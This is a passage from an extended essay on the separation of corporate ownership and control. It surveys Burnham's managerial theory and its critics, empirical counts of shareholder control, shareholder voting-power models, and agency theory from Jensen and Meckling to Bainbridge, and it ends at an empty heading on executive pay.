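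Shareholders are in much the same position. They may have the right to dismiss the board, but they learn how the company is doing mostly from the people they would be dismissing. If the managers report that a cheaper factory was impossible, few shareholders can tell whether that is true. The managers can also keep a plan they dislike from reaching the board, which gives them power on the agenda test even if they would lose an open vote.

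This power depends on what other sources of information the master has. Weber argued that an absolute monarch is especially helpless because all his information comes from the bureaucracy, while a constitutional king can control his officials better because other people criticise them in public. An independent auditor or a rival firm's results can give shareholders some of the same help. The knowledge argument therefore supports a more limited conclusion than Burnham's. Managers have power over shareholders to the extent that they are hard to replace and know things shareholders cannot check. These conditions can change, and they do not make managers the owners.

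### Who decides what, and who decides how

Macdonald had known and admired Burnham in the Trotskyist movement. He agreed that a new kind of society, neither capitalist nor socialist, was emerging, but denied that managers would rule it.

Burnham admitted that the Soviet or German secret police might remove a manager, but thought it more important that another manager would take his place. Macdonald replied in Partisan Review that an American firm that fires a workman replaces him with another workman, who is also essential to production, so by Burnham's reasoning the United States was a workers' state.

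Macdonald's more serious objection was that Burnham had confused deciding what to produce with deciding how to produce it. Burnham had not counted engineers as managers because they worked within policies that managers set. Macdonald applied the same reasoning to the managers, arguing that in Germany and Russia politicians decided what to produce and managers carried it out, so the politicians ruled. He also rejected Burnham's comparison of managers with the early capitalists, because the capitalists' markets had determined what people made as well as how.

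Macdonald also doubted that managers had a policy of their own. Burnham believed that their position pushed them towards solutions that would end capitalism. Macdonald pointed to William Knudsen, a manager who remained loyal to capitalism, and Bernard Baruch, a capitalist who advocated "managerial" policies. Two examples are weak evidence, but Burnham had offered little evidence for his own view. His main argument was that capitalists' opposition to the New Deal showed that its measures were anticapitalist. Macdonald replied in Partisan Review that their opposition to Roosevelt did not by itself show that capitalism was the issue.

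Burnham gave a possible answer in a summary of his theory for Partisan Review (1941), where he said the managers would rule together with political allies and largely fuse with them. This makes the theory harder to refute, but it gives up the original explanation. If the rulers include politicians who have never run a factory, running factories cannot explain their power. A contributor to Partisan Review (1945) thought that Macdonald's own theory of the new society differed from Burnham's only on minor points, and mostly in wording.

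The difference matters more inside a company. A plant superintendent who decides how to build a car may have no say in whether the company builds cars or tractors, or closes the plant. If the shareholders do not make those decisions, directors and top executives mostly do. Macdonald's distinction is therefore compatible with managerial power in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but it implies that most of the people Burnham called managers do not have that power.

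### What became of the predictions

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell judged Burnham probably more right than wrong about the present and the recent past, including the "diminishing importance of the individual capitalist or shareholder". He considered the dispute over managers and politicians secondary. But he found that the Burnham forecasts that could be checked had failed. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, to attack Russia only after beating Britain, and then to defeat Russia too. By the winter of 1944 he was describing Russia as close to conquering all of Eurasia.

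Orwell noticed that each of Burnham's forecasts assumed that whatever was happening at the time would continue. He blamed this on a worship of power, which is harder to show than the pattern. He also accepted that the mistakes did not disprove the general theory, and he shared one of its main assumptions, that capitalism was doomed.

Burnham showed the same habit in his economics. He wrote that new private investment had nearly ceased over the previous seven or eight years, while federal investment had been more than five times as large. He took this as a clear sign of where the economy was heading, but those were Depression years, and private investment recovered after the war.

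Burnham's main economic prediction was that the state would own the major industries and that individuals would have no direct property rights in them. By the mid-1960s, the end of the fifty years he had allowed, this described the Soviet bloc and China but not the United States. Britain nationalised coal, the railways and steel after 1945, then sold most of its state industries back to private investors in the 1980s and 1990s. Russia privatised much of its industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Burnham could have pointed to the growth of regulation, because he counted government control of a firm as a step away from capitalism even where private owners kept legal title. But regulated companies kept making profits for private shareholders, which he had expected to end.

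Burnham was also wrong about new fortunes. He cited Lundberg's finding that only one newcomer had joined the sixty richest families since the First World War, and concluded that managers could no longer become great capitalists. The founders of Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook later became great capitalists by holding shares in companies they ran.

His prediction about income failed just as clearly. He expected dividends to disappear under managerial rule and managers to receive privileges according to rank, perhaps as cars and houses rather than money. Instead, S&P 500 companies returned about $1.6 trillion to shareholders in 2024 through dividends and share buybacks, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices.

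Payouts can rise because companies grow, so the proportion of corporate income that goes to shareholders is a better test. In *How the Wealth Was Won*, the economists Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson estimated that about 40 per cent of the rise in the value of American corporate equity between 1989 and 2017 came from a shift of income towards shareholders, mostly at the expense of workers' pay. The rise from 1952 to 1988 was much smaller, and economic growth could account for all of it. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but the shift they describe is in the opposite direction to the one Burnham described.

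Higher pay for chief executives would not make Burnham's prediction correct either. He counted high executive salaries as part of the capitalists' share, and he expected the people running production to gain.

Shareholders' continued income therefore counts against Burnham's argument, but it does not show which step is wrong. Managers may hold power because they control access to the means of production, yet not receive the preferential share of income that was supposed to follow. Or shareholders may never have lost as much control as Burnham thought, in which case managers are not in power.

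## Recounts of corporate control, 1940 to 2009

Means's count covered a single year, and he had to guess about many of the firms. Later researchers had better records but still reached different answers. The first large recount, *The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest Nonfinancial Corporations* (Goldsmith, Parmelee and colleagues, 1940), examined the twenty largest shareholdings in each company. It was produced for the Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and the President had set up to study the concentration of economic power.

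The economist Robert Larner repeated Means's study in 1966. Philip Burch looked for family control in 1972, and David Kotz for bank control in 1978. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) studied large companies in 27 wealthy economies. *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (Holderness, 2009) sampled American listed companies of all sizes. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) compared most of these results with those of many other studies.

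| Study | Sample | Stake required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith and colleagues | 200 largest US nonfinancial firms, about 1937 | No fixed minimum | Families controlled about 40%, other corporations about 30%; about 30% had no dominant group |
| Larner | 200 largest US nonfinancial firms, 1963 | 10% | 85% had no controlling holder |
| Burch | 300 largest US industrial firms, 1965 | 5%, held by a family with a board seat | 43% probably under family control, 16% possibly, 41% probably under management control |
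| Kotz | 200 largest US nonfinancial firms, 1969 | 5%, voted by a bank, if nobody else had 10% | Banks controlled 26% |
| La Porta and colleagues | Large firms in 27 economies, about 1995 | 20% | Few firms lacked a controlling holder, except where the law protected shareholders very well |
| Holderness | 375 US listed firms, 1995 | 5% | 96% had at least one such holder |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. A company whose largest shareholder owns 7 per cent of its shares would count towards both Larner's 85 per cent and Holderness's 96 per cent.

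### From 1937 to 1963

The government study and Larner's both covered the 200 largest nonfinancial firms, as Means had. The share of firms with a dominant holder fell from about 70 per cent in the government study to 15 per cent in Larner's, but part of the fall came from a change in method.

Goldsmith and colleagues defined dominance broadly. They thought the Rockefeller family still had working control of five oil companies through stakes of 10 to 20 per cent. They also counted smaller stakes as dominant if the holders were represented in management and the other shares were widely scattered.

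The economist Robert Gordon re-examined the government study's figures in 1945. He removed 24 companies that other corporations controlled through majority ownership or a lease, which left 176. The study had found a dominant group in 118 of these. But in 60 of the 118, the group held less than 30 per cent of the shares, and in 33 of those 60, two or more families or corporations shared the stake. Gordon concluded that a small, compact group probably controlled less than a third of the 176 through its own shares. Whether he was right depends on whether two families with 12 per cent each would vote together, which a list of shareholdings cannot show.

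Some of the change was real. Larner set his threshold at 10 per cent, half of Means's, which should have identified more controlling shareholders, but he found far fewer. He counted only eight firms controlled through a legal device, compared with 41 in 1929. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Pyramids of America*, found that large pyramids had dominated many American industries until the middle of the century, while most listed American firms now stand alone.

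### What a 10 per cent block is worth

Burch and John Palmer both worked from Fortune magazine's list of the 500 largest industrial companies for 1965. Palmer required a 10 per cent stake and found that owners controlled 33 per cent of the companies. Burch required only 5 per cent and a board seat, and found probable family control in 43 per cent and possible control in another 16 per cent. Burch studied only the 300 largest companies, where shares are usually more scattered, so his figure should have been lower than Palmer's. His lower threshold probably explains much of the difference, though he also relied heavily on press reports, which may have revealed stakes that Palmer missed.

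There is no percentage at which control always begins, because a block's value depends on what the other shareholders do. Suppose one holder has 10 per cent of the votes and 900 others have 0.1 per cent each. If the others vote as if by tossing a coin, about 450 of them will side with the block. The block needs only 400 of them to reach half the votes. The standard deviation is 15, so the block loses only if its support falls more than three standard deviations below average. Counting a tie as half a win, and writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its chance of winning is:

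P(win) ≈ Φ((450 − 400) ÷ 15) ≈ 99.96%

Cubbin and Leech (1983), in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control*, proposed this probability as a measure of the largest shareholder's voting power. They called it the degree of control. Leech (2002), in *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies*, relates it to a power index, which is the probability that the block's vote decides the outcome:

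power index = 2 × degree of control − 1

The 10 per cent holder has a power index of about 0.999, close to that of a majority owner. The measure therefore suggests that scattered ownership can make a shareholder with a modest stake very powerful. In an earlier study, *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies*, Leech (1988) found that voting power was more concentrated than ownership in every case.

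If 80 per cent of the 900 small holders sign the management's proxy form, the managers have 72 per cent of the votes, and the block loses by 72 to 28 even if everyone else joins it. Much weaker support for the managers can also defeat the block. If each small holder sides with them with a probability of 56 per cent instead of 50, the block's chance of winning falls from 99.96 per cent to about 39 per cent. The block looks powerful in the first calculation only because the small holders' votes nearly cancel out, and the proxy machinery gives managers a way to prevent that.

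Leech recognises that the model works best when shareholders have no common reason to prefer either side, such as when they choose between two candidates for chief executive with similar records. An election in which only the managers send out proxy forms is far from meeting this condition.

Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 per cent of the shares of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, four times as much as the next largest holder, and asked for representation on the board. In *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, Lipartito and Morii report that the company's president, Frederick Fish, replied that he thought it unwise for any particular stock interest to have a representative on the board. A 5 per cent rule would have counted Mackay as a controlling shareholder, even though the directors could refuse his request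 because they voted 36 per cent of the stock through a trust agreement and had proxies as well.

Lipartito and Morii think that treating this company as a leading example of owners losing control to managers is incomplete, because its shares were exceptionally dispersed for the time. But the dispute does show that a shareholder can hold by far the largest stake and still lack control.

### Hidden families and shared directors

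In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin argued that the counts missed controlling owners. A family can divide its shares among relatives, trusts, holding companies and nominees, so no single entry in the records looks large. It may also influence the firm through other companies that lend to it, own part of it or share its directors. Zeitlin thought the separation of ownership and control might be a "pseudofact", and he wanted researchers to investigate these connections firm by firm before concluding that no owner was in control.

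A simple count of individual shareholdings could miss a large family block, such as the du Ponts'. Goldsmith and colleagues found that members of the family had 43.9 per cent of the votes in the chemical company E. I. du Pont de Nemours. About 75 relatives from three generations shared this block, and none of them directly owned more than 0.70 per cent of the common stock.

The largest single holder of Du Pont was an investment company, Christiana Securities, with 27.6 per cent. The dominant shareholder in Christiana was a family holding company, owned mainly by about a dozen nephews and nieces of Pierre du Pont and their children. Du Pont held 23 per cent of General Motors, enough for working control. A researcher who looked only at General Motors' largest shareholder would have classified it as controlled by another corporation and missed the family's role.

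Zeitlin's objection is more damaging to Larner's count because Larner relied mainly on proxy statements and annual reports, while the government researchers could send questionnaires to companies and large shareholders. Counting relatives separately can hide a controlling owner, but grouping them together can lead researchers to find one where none exists. Goldsmith and colleagues called the du Pont block unassailable if its members acted together, but 75 people may not always do so.

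Links between firms are harder to interpret. *Who Rules America?* describes 25 companies whose 153 directors also sat on the boards of 214 other corporations. A shared director can pass on information or speak in favor of another company, but the link alone does not show which company influences the other, or whether either does.

### Banks that could vote but seldom fought

Banks could also hold large blocks of votes through the shares their trust departments managed for clients. In 1968 a congressional subcommittee under Wright Patman published a survey of 49 major banks. In nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of these banks held at least 5 per cent of the common stock. Berle said the same year that fifteen or twenty big banks could mobilise voting control of a very large part of American industry.

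Kotz argued that "ultimate power" lay with bankers. He counted a bank as having partial control if it could vote 5 per cent of the shares and nobody had 10 per cent. For full control, he required the bank to have 10 per cent itself, face no other holder of that size, and be either a leading supplier of capital or strongly represented on the board. By these definitions, banks controlled 52 of the 200 largest firms. Cheffins and Bank point out that banks did not control the other 148.

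Banks also rarely behaved like owners. Their trust departments sometimes voted against managers, but they usually sold the shares of a disappointing company instead of trying to change it. A bank that used clients' shares to win business for itself could face a lawsuit from those clients. If it chose investments to gain control, it risked earning less than its competitors. Many trust departments therefore had rules limiting them to less than 10 per cent of any class of shares. Bankers sat on many boards, but Edward Herman found that top managers had almost always invited them.

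In *Corporate Control, Corporate Power* (1981), Herman distinguished controlling a firm from constraining it. Those in control make the key decisions, such as what to invest in and who should run the business, while those who constrain the firm can only rule out some of its choices. For example, a lender whose contract forbids dividends above $10 million has power over the dividend, but cannot choose the company's products or its chief executive. A trust department with 6 per cent of the shares may also constrain managers, if they avoid plans that would lead it to sell its shares.

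Herman classified 83 per cent of the 200 largest nonfinancial companies in 1974 as management-controlled, even though he accepted stakes as small as 5 per cent as a basis for minority control. He also thought that outside pressures kept managers strongly interested in profit. By Dahl's measure, a constraint counts as power because it changes what managers are likely to do. Shareholders in a management-controlled firm can therefore have some power over particular decisions. Researchers cannot find that power by counting stakes, because they would need to know what the managers wanted to do and why they gave it up.

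### Other countries, and smaller American companies

La Porta and colleagues traced chains of ownership to find who ultimately controlled large firms in each country they studied. Families or the state usually did, and their share of the votes was typically much larger than their claim on the profits. Scattered ownership was common only in economies with very good legal protection for shareholders.

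Wealthy countries had access to much the same technology, but in most of them families or governments still controlled the large firms. This undermines any claim that large-scale production by itself takes control away from owners, including Burnham's view that the technical demands of modern industry would bring managers to power everywhere.

Holderness questioned whether the United States was an exception. In his sample, shareholders who each held at least 5 per cent of a company's stock together owned an average of 39 per cent. Among companies with such a shareholder, the largest block averaged 26 per cent, and a family held it in just over half. The average company in his sample was therefore much closer to minority control than to the Pennsylvania Railroad of 1929.

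Cheffins and Bank defended the older view mainly by pointing to company size. The large companies in the S&P 500 index made up about three-quarters of the American stock market by value, but only about a tenth of listed companies by number. In one study using data from the mid-1990s, 61 per cent of the 500 largest companies had no shareholder with a stake of 10 per cent or more, and 86 per cent had none with 20 per cent or more. So most listed companies could have a large shareholder while most of the market's value was in companies without one.

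Cheffins and Bank also doubted that Holderness's figures were right for smaller companies. Marco Becht had used a 1997 commercial database of more than 4,000 companies and found no shareholder with at least 5 per cent in 49 per cent of those on the New York Stock Exchange and 42 per cent of those on NASDAQ. Holderness had drawn his sample from much the same population, yet found such a shareholder in nearly every company. Cheffins and Bank accept that his data may have been better, because he read each company's filings himself.

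As further evidence, they used a 2004 change to the S&P indices, which reduced the weight of companies where insiders, governments or other corporations held more than 10 per cent. Only 30 per cent of the 400 medium-sized companies and 36 per cent of the 600 small ones had their weight reduced. But these two indices included only companies with at least half their shares in public hands, which excluded most majority-owned companies. S&P also used a 10 per cent threshold where Holderness used 5, and ignored stakes held by institutional investors. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether his figures were too high.

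The defence works well for the largest American companies and less well for the rest. Cheffins and Bank themselves conclude only that the separation is an appropriate reference point, and that ownership and control have never been completely separated.

### Galbraith's technostructure

Researchers usually classify a company as management-controlled if they find no large shareholder. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the few people at the top often lacked power too. He thought it had passed to the "technostructure", his name for everyone who contributes specialised knowledge to the firm's group decisions. This group was much larger than management in the usual sense, since it included many engineers, lawyers, salespeople and accountants as well as senior executives.

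Galbraith thought that a successful firm had to leave its groups of specialists alone, because executives who often overruled them would make worse decisions. Suppose a car company is planning a new engine. Metallurgists know which alloys will survive the heat, production engineers know what the factory can make, and market researchers have estimated what buyers will pay. Each group has to trust information that it cannot easily check. Together they reject ninety-nine designs and recommend one. To overrule them sensibly, the chief executive would need to understand what they know, and would probably have to learn it from them.

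Shareholders were in an even weaker position. Galbraith thought they had little reason to interfere, and little chance of succeeding, as long as the firm earned enough to pay its usual dividend and finance its own investment. He expected the technostructure to use this freedom to pursue the firm's growth as well as its security.

His argument is strongest on the agenda test, since the board never sees the ninety-nine rejected designs. It is weaker when the question is whether to keep making engines. A board can close the engine plant, sell it or demand a 10 per cent cut in costs without understanding metallurgy, and the specialists may lose their jobs as a result. Macdonald's objection to Burnham applies too, because deciding how to make something is different from deciding whether to make it.

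Counts of shareholdings cannot settle the disagreement between Galbraith and those who believe top managers are in charge. Each of the 169 firms in which Larner found no controlling shareholder could have had a dominant chief executive, a powerful technostructure or a board that took orders from a lender, and its shareholder list might look the same in each case.

### Which claims about shareholders the counts can refute

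The counts refute the claim that each shareholder has a meaningful amount of power. In Leech's example, a company has one 30 per cent holder and 70 holders of 1 per cent each. Even if everyone votes at random, a particular 1 per cent holder decides the outcome only about once in 7,300 votes. Percentages can understate some investors' importance, since 1 per cent of the hundredth-largest British company was worth about £29 million when Leech wrote, but most shareholders have far less than that.

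Whether any shareholder has power must be determined firm by firm. The counts indicate that the Pennsylvania Railroad very probably had no such shareholder, and that any company with a majority owner does. The claim that large firms generally have a shareholder with power is false in the United States but true in most of the countries that La Porta and colleagues studied. For stakes between about 5 and 20 per cent, the answer depends on proxies, family ties and the outcomes of past disputes.

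Shareholders together always have all the votes, so no count can refute the claim that they have power as a body. But a count can show how many of them would have to cooperate. Even the twenty largest holders of the Pennsylvania Railroad together fell far short of a majority. In 456 of the largest American industrial companies in 1980, according to a study that Cheffins and Bank cite, the five largest holders together had an average of 28.8 per cent. Five investors with that many votes could organise a revolt much more easily, but the figures do not show whether they would try.

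## Agency theory recasts managers as shareholders' agents, 1976 to 1985

By the 1970s most economists took it for granted that the largest American companies had no controlling shareholder. Michael Jensen and William Meckling asked why, if managers could do as they liked with shareholders' money, millions of people kept buying shares instead of bonds. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), they answered that investors expect managers to serve themselves to some extent and pay less for the shares because of it.

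*The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), an appraisal of Jensen's work, traces it to the central idea that people in an organisation have different interests and the organisation has to limit the costs of their conflicts. Jensen and Meckling turned from Berle and Means's question of who had power over a company to the question of what it cost investors to let someone else run it.

### Principals, agents and agency costs

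In an agency relationship, one or more people (the principals) engage someone else (the agent) to do something for them and let the agent make some of the decisions. An agent who cares about his own interests will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of three things:

1. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, through budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as by watching him.
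2. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee his own good behaviour, for example by promising an independent audit.
3. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have been best for the principal.

These costs arise at every level of a firm. A chief executive cannot watch his divisional vice-presidents perfectly, so they can divert some of the company's resources to their own ends, just as he can divert some of the shareholders'. Galbraith had also argued that people below the top escape control, though he thought the firm needed their independence.

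Jensen and Meckling also denied that a firm has purposes of its own. They called it a legal fiction through which individuals make contracts, and compared its behaviour to a wheat market's. Dodd had relied on the opposite view in 1932, when he argued that managers serve a corporate person with a sense of social responsibility. But the contractual view does not favour shareholders' claim to ownership either, because it makes them one party among many, with a contractual right to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid.

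### Who pays for the perquisites

The article's main example is an owner-manager who enjoys perquisites that the company pays for, such as thick carpets, a larger computer than he needs, or supplies bought from his friends. Suppose, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, that perquisites costing F are worth 20√F to him and that the company would be worth 2,000 if he took none.

As sole owner he bears the full cost, so he chooses F to maximise:

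20√F − F

The best choice is 100. The perquisites are then worth 200 to him, which is a gain of 100. If he sells half the shares, each dollar of perquisites costs him only 50 cents because the new shareholders bear the rest. He now maximises:

20√F − 0.5F

He therefore spends 400 of the company's money on perquisites that are worth 400 to him, which reduces the joint gain to him and the new shareholders from 100 to 0. Who bears this loss depends on what the new shareholders expected when they bought their shares.

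| | Keeps all the shares | Sells half to buyers who expect him to spend 100 | Sells half to buyers who expect him to spend 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cash he receives | 0 | 950 | 800 |
| Value of the shares he keeps | 1,900 | 800 | 800 |
| Value of the perquisites to him | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| His total | 2,100 | 2,150 | 2,000 |
| Buyers' gain or loss | none | −150 | 0 |

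Naive buyers lose 150. Buyers who foresee his behaviour pay 800 and lose nothing, and the seller ends up 100 worse off than before the sale. He may still want to sell if the cash lets him make a profitable investment he could not otherwise afford, or if he does not want all his wealth in one company.

Because the seller bears the loss, he has a reason to reduce it. Suppose that audits costing the company 30 would limit his perquisites to 144, which he values at 240. The company is then worth 1,826, foresighted buyers pay 913 for half, and his total rises from 2,000 to 2,066. The agency cost is now 34, which consists of 30 for monitoring and a residual loss of 4. If he pays for the audits himself, the 30 becomes a bonding cost and his total is the same. Jensen and Meckling used this reasoning to explain why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors.

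They also thought that calling a company wasteful because it has agency costs was a mistake, like calling an economy inefficient because iron ore is scarce. They expected critics of the corporation to describe a workable arrangement with lower costs and explain why it had not already replaced the corporation. That demand is reasonable when the person who bears the costs also chooses the arrangement, as a founder does when he first sells shares. It is less reasonable when the managers never owned the company and can block changes that would make their lives harder.

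The example also gives implausible results when the manager's stake is small. A manager with a fraction α of the shares would spend 100/α², so with a fifth of them he would want to spend 2,500, more than the company is worth. Managers of the largest firms usually own far less than a fifth and do not spend the company's entire value, so something besides their own shares must restrain them. Jensen and Meckling pointed to competition from other potential managers and to the owners' option of selling the firm. They expected agency costs to be higher where a manager was harder to replace, which fits Weber's objection to Burnham. But they did not think competition in product markets would eliminate these costs, because a firm can survive if its rivals' agency costs are just as high.

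Jensen and Meckling did not think perquisites were necessarily the main problem. A manager with a small stake in the firm may avoid a profitable new venture because learning about it is too much trouble, and an audit of the accounts will not reveal this.

### Protection without votes

Jensen and Meckling assumed that the outside shareholders could not vote. They noted that the right to hire and fire the manager has its own value, but left that question to later work, along with the role of the board and the cost to shareholders of acting together. The model therefore leaves out most of what Berle and Means meant by control.

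The foresighted buyers in the example cannot remove the manager, overrule him or put a proposal to a vote. They get a fair return only because they paid 800 instead of 950. The discount compensates them for the manager's conduct but does not stop it, just as a lower price compensates a house buyer for a leaking roof but does not repair it.

Investors have some power before they buy. The seller agrees to audits because he would get a lower price without them, so by Dahl's measure the buyers have changed what he does. Much of that power disappears after the sale. If the manager later develops more expensive tastes than anyone expected, the share price falls, and a shareholder who sells still bears the loss. The manager has a reason to protect his reputation if he expects to raise more money from investors, but Galbraith's mature corporation rarely needed to because it paid for its investments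 out of its own profits.

### The market for managers

In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) asked what could restrain managers who owned no shares. He did not expect shareholders to do it, because they spread their risk over many companies and have little reason to watch any one closely.

Fama thought that managers' concern for their careers could remove much of the need for shareholders to watch them. Other employers judge a manager partly by how well his company has done, so a manager who wastes the company's money on himself can expect worse job offers and lower pay. If his future pay falls by as much as he took, he gains nothing. Managers also have a reason to monitor each other, because a bad chief executive damages the prospects of everyone who works for him.

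Suppose a manager spends $300,000 of the company's money on himself, and employers respond by paying him $20,000 a year less until he retires at 65. Ignoring interest, this costs him $500,000 if he is 40, but only $40,000 if he is 63. Jensen and Meckling had seen the same problem with reputation, which cannot reduce agency costs to zero because people do not live forever. Employers must also be able to tell whether poor results are the manager's fault, which is hardest in the complicated businesses where managers have the most freedom.

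Even if this market works perfectly, it is little evidence of shareholder power. Mostly directors and executives decide whether to offer the manager his next job, and the shareholders need not do anything. They are like Means's child with an honest guardian, except that this guardian is honest because he hopes to work for other children. Fama accepted something close to this view. He argued that the firm is a set of contracts, which nobody owns, and that giving up the idea of shareholders as owners makes it easier to see that they need not control the firm's decisions.

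### Proposing decisions and approving them

Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who make decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They divided each decision into four steps. When a car company builds a factory, for example, a division proposes it, the board approves it, the division builds it, and the board checks whether it performs as promised. Fama and Jensen called the proposing and building "decision management" and the approving and checking "decision control".

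Fama and Jensen hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers bear little of the financial risk give decision management (proposing and carrying out decisions) and decision control (approving and monitoring them) to different people. A shopkeeper can safely do all four herself because she loses her own money if she chooses badly, whereas a manager in a large company who could approve his own proposals would be spending other people's money.

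"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) applies the same argument to large professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, as well as companies. This makes the theory more general but weakens it as evidence that shareholders have power. A university or charity may have trustees who approve its president's plans, yet it has no shareholders. A board's ability to reject plans therefore does not show that its power comes from shareholders.

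The division of labour also lets managers set much of the agenda. A record of approvals does not show whether the approvers are deferring to managers or managers are proposing only what they expect to be approved, as a president might send Congress only the bills it is likely to pass.

Fama and Jensen relied partly on natural selection, in which organisations that control their agency problems badly lose business to those that control them well. This is a good reason to expect some control of managers, but it does not show that the surviving rules are the best ones for shareholders, because managers and lawmakers can also keep a rule in place. Hostile takeovers were supposed to check managers from outside when a board failed, but a board can try to block them.

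### Why some firms have large shareholders

If scattered ownership let managers waste money, firms with large shareholders should be more profitable. Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, tested this on 511 large American companies. The five largest shareholders together held about 25 per cent of a company's shares on average, but the figure ranged from 1 to 87 per cent.

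Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn first asked why ownership was much more concentrated in some firms than in others. They expected less concentration in large firms, where a given percentage of the shares costs more and ties up more of the holder's wealth. They expected more in firms with unstable markets or technology, where managers' decisions matter more and are harder for outsiders to judge. They also expected less in banks and utilities, where regulators already monitor managers and leave large shareholders less to do, and more in newspapers and sports teams, which some people want to own for reasons other than profit.

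The results fitted these expectations, although the explanations accounted for only about a third of the variation. The five largest shareholders in media companies held about 13 percentage points more of the shares than their counterparts at similar companies outside the media. Families and individuals accounted for the difference. Institutional investors, who presumably get less pleasure from influencing public opinion, did not hold significantly larger stakes in media companies than in others.

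Demsetz and Lehn then found no significant relationship between the concentration of ownership and the accounting rate of profit, after allowing for company size, regulation, risk and some accounting differences. They had expected this, because they thought shareholders would accept weaker control over managers only if they gained something in return, such as cheaper capital. They concluded that the data did not support Berle and Means.

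That conclusion is too strong if the question is who has power. One would expect equal profits if shareholders had sensibly chosen how closely to control each firm, but also if managers served shareholders for reasons of their own, or if the five largest holders were mostly bank trust departments that never challenged anyone. It is also misleading to say that scattered shareholders choose an ownership structure. A founder may choose one when he sells his shares, but later investors only choose whether to buy.

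A few cases in the article show how a powerful shareholder may harm the others. Walt Disney allegedly held down his company's share price by keeping much of its film library off television, and the shares rose 25 per cent shortly after his death. Gulf and Western's shares rose 42 per cent after its dominant owner died, and Chock Full O'Nuts's rose 22 per cent. Demsetz and Lehn presented these as ad hoc examples, and a company's shares can rise for many reasons. But if the shares rose because these owners had died, as is usually supposed, some owners had enough control to indulge themselves at other shareholders' expense.

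Later researchers disagreed about how to measure the effect of ownership on performance. According to Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), Randall Morck and colleagues re-examined the effect in 1988, using the firm's market value relative to its assets, and also found no significant linear relationship. When they let the effect vary with the size of the directors' stake, value rose with the stake, then fell, then rose again. One explanation is that directors with a moderate stake are hard to remove but don't yet own enough to care about waste. Morck and colleagues treated ownership as given, but Demsetz and Villalonga stress that it may itself depend on performance. A director who expects the company to do well has a reason to keep more shares.

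### Executive pay and profits in the 1930s

Stigler and Friedland (1983), in *The Literature of Economics*, had already looked for such differences among the firms Means had classified. They found none in pay, and only one of their five regressions on profits gave a significant result. Demsetz and Lehn cited the pay result as a rejection of the separation thesis.

The one significant profit result is not much help to Berle and Means. If control had no effect at all, and the five regressions were independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, at least one of them would still appear significant about 23 per cent of the time:

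1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

But Means's doubtful classifications could have hidden a large effect. If managers who answered to nobody earned $9,000 more, but a third of the firms in each class belonged in the other, the average difference between the classes would be only $3,000, which is much harder to detect.

Salary is also a poor measure of the behaviour that worried Jensen and Meckling. Their model holds the manager's salary constant and lets him take benefits in other ways, so this behaviour would not show up in a comparison of salaries, though it should noticeably reduce profits if it was expensive enough.

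### Whose agents are the directors?

Agency theorists generally start from the premise that shareholders are the principals. Jensen and Meckling wrote that the relationship between shareholders and managers fits the definition of "a pure agency relationship". But in a large company the board usually hires the managers, and shareholders cannot give the board orders. The theory is useful for working out what happens if managers ought to serve shareholders, but it is not evidence that shareholders are in charge.

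The law professors Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout rejected the premise in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999). They started from the fact that employees, lenders and others, as well as shareholders, make investments in a company that they cannot easily take elsewhere. Suppose a company promises an engineer a higher salary if she spends two years learning a production process that no other company uses. Once she has learned it, shareholders who controlled the company directly could break the promise, since her knowledge is worth little to anyone else. If she foresees this, she will not learn the process.

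Blair and Stout argued that everyone in her position, shareholders included, can benefit from handing control to a board that none of them commands. The board settles disputes over who gets what and keeps the team together. On this view, shareholders' weakness helps the arrangement work, and directors are more like trustees for the company than agents of its shareholders.

Only shareholders normally elect the board, so an engineer should not have much confidence that it will judge fairly between her and them. Blair and Stout could reply that in companies with scattered shareholders the vote is too weak to make directors obey. Their theory therefore needs the separation of ownership and control that Berle and Means described, and works less well for a company with a majority owner. It also gives the engineer no way to make the board protect her. If directors side with whoever can do the company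 most harm, an easily replaced employee gets little from their independence.

Stephen Bainbridge's *Director Primacy* (2003) gives the board similar authority but a different purpose. He thinks directors should aim to increase shareholders' wealth, but shareholders should not generally tell them how. In his account, the board hires capital from shareholders much as it hires labour, and is not the shareholders' agent.

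His main argument comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. If one person can review every decision that another makes, the reviewer has become the decision-maker. If thousands of scattered shareholders could review the board's decisions, the company would therefore lose the advantage of having one small, informed group in charge. Lucian Bebchuk, a critic of strong boards, replied that shareholders can have more power without reviewing everything. They could, for example, have the right to initiate changes to the company's charter and leave business decisions to the directors. The two disagree partly about how often shareholders would use such a right, and whether it would make directors behave better or only more timidly.

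Bainbridge's theory is a useful check on the benefit test. It describes, without contradiction, a company that is run entirely for its shareholders but gives them very little power.

### Who sets the chief executive's pay?

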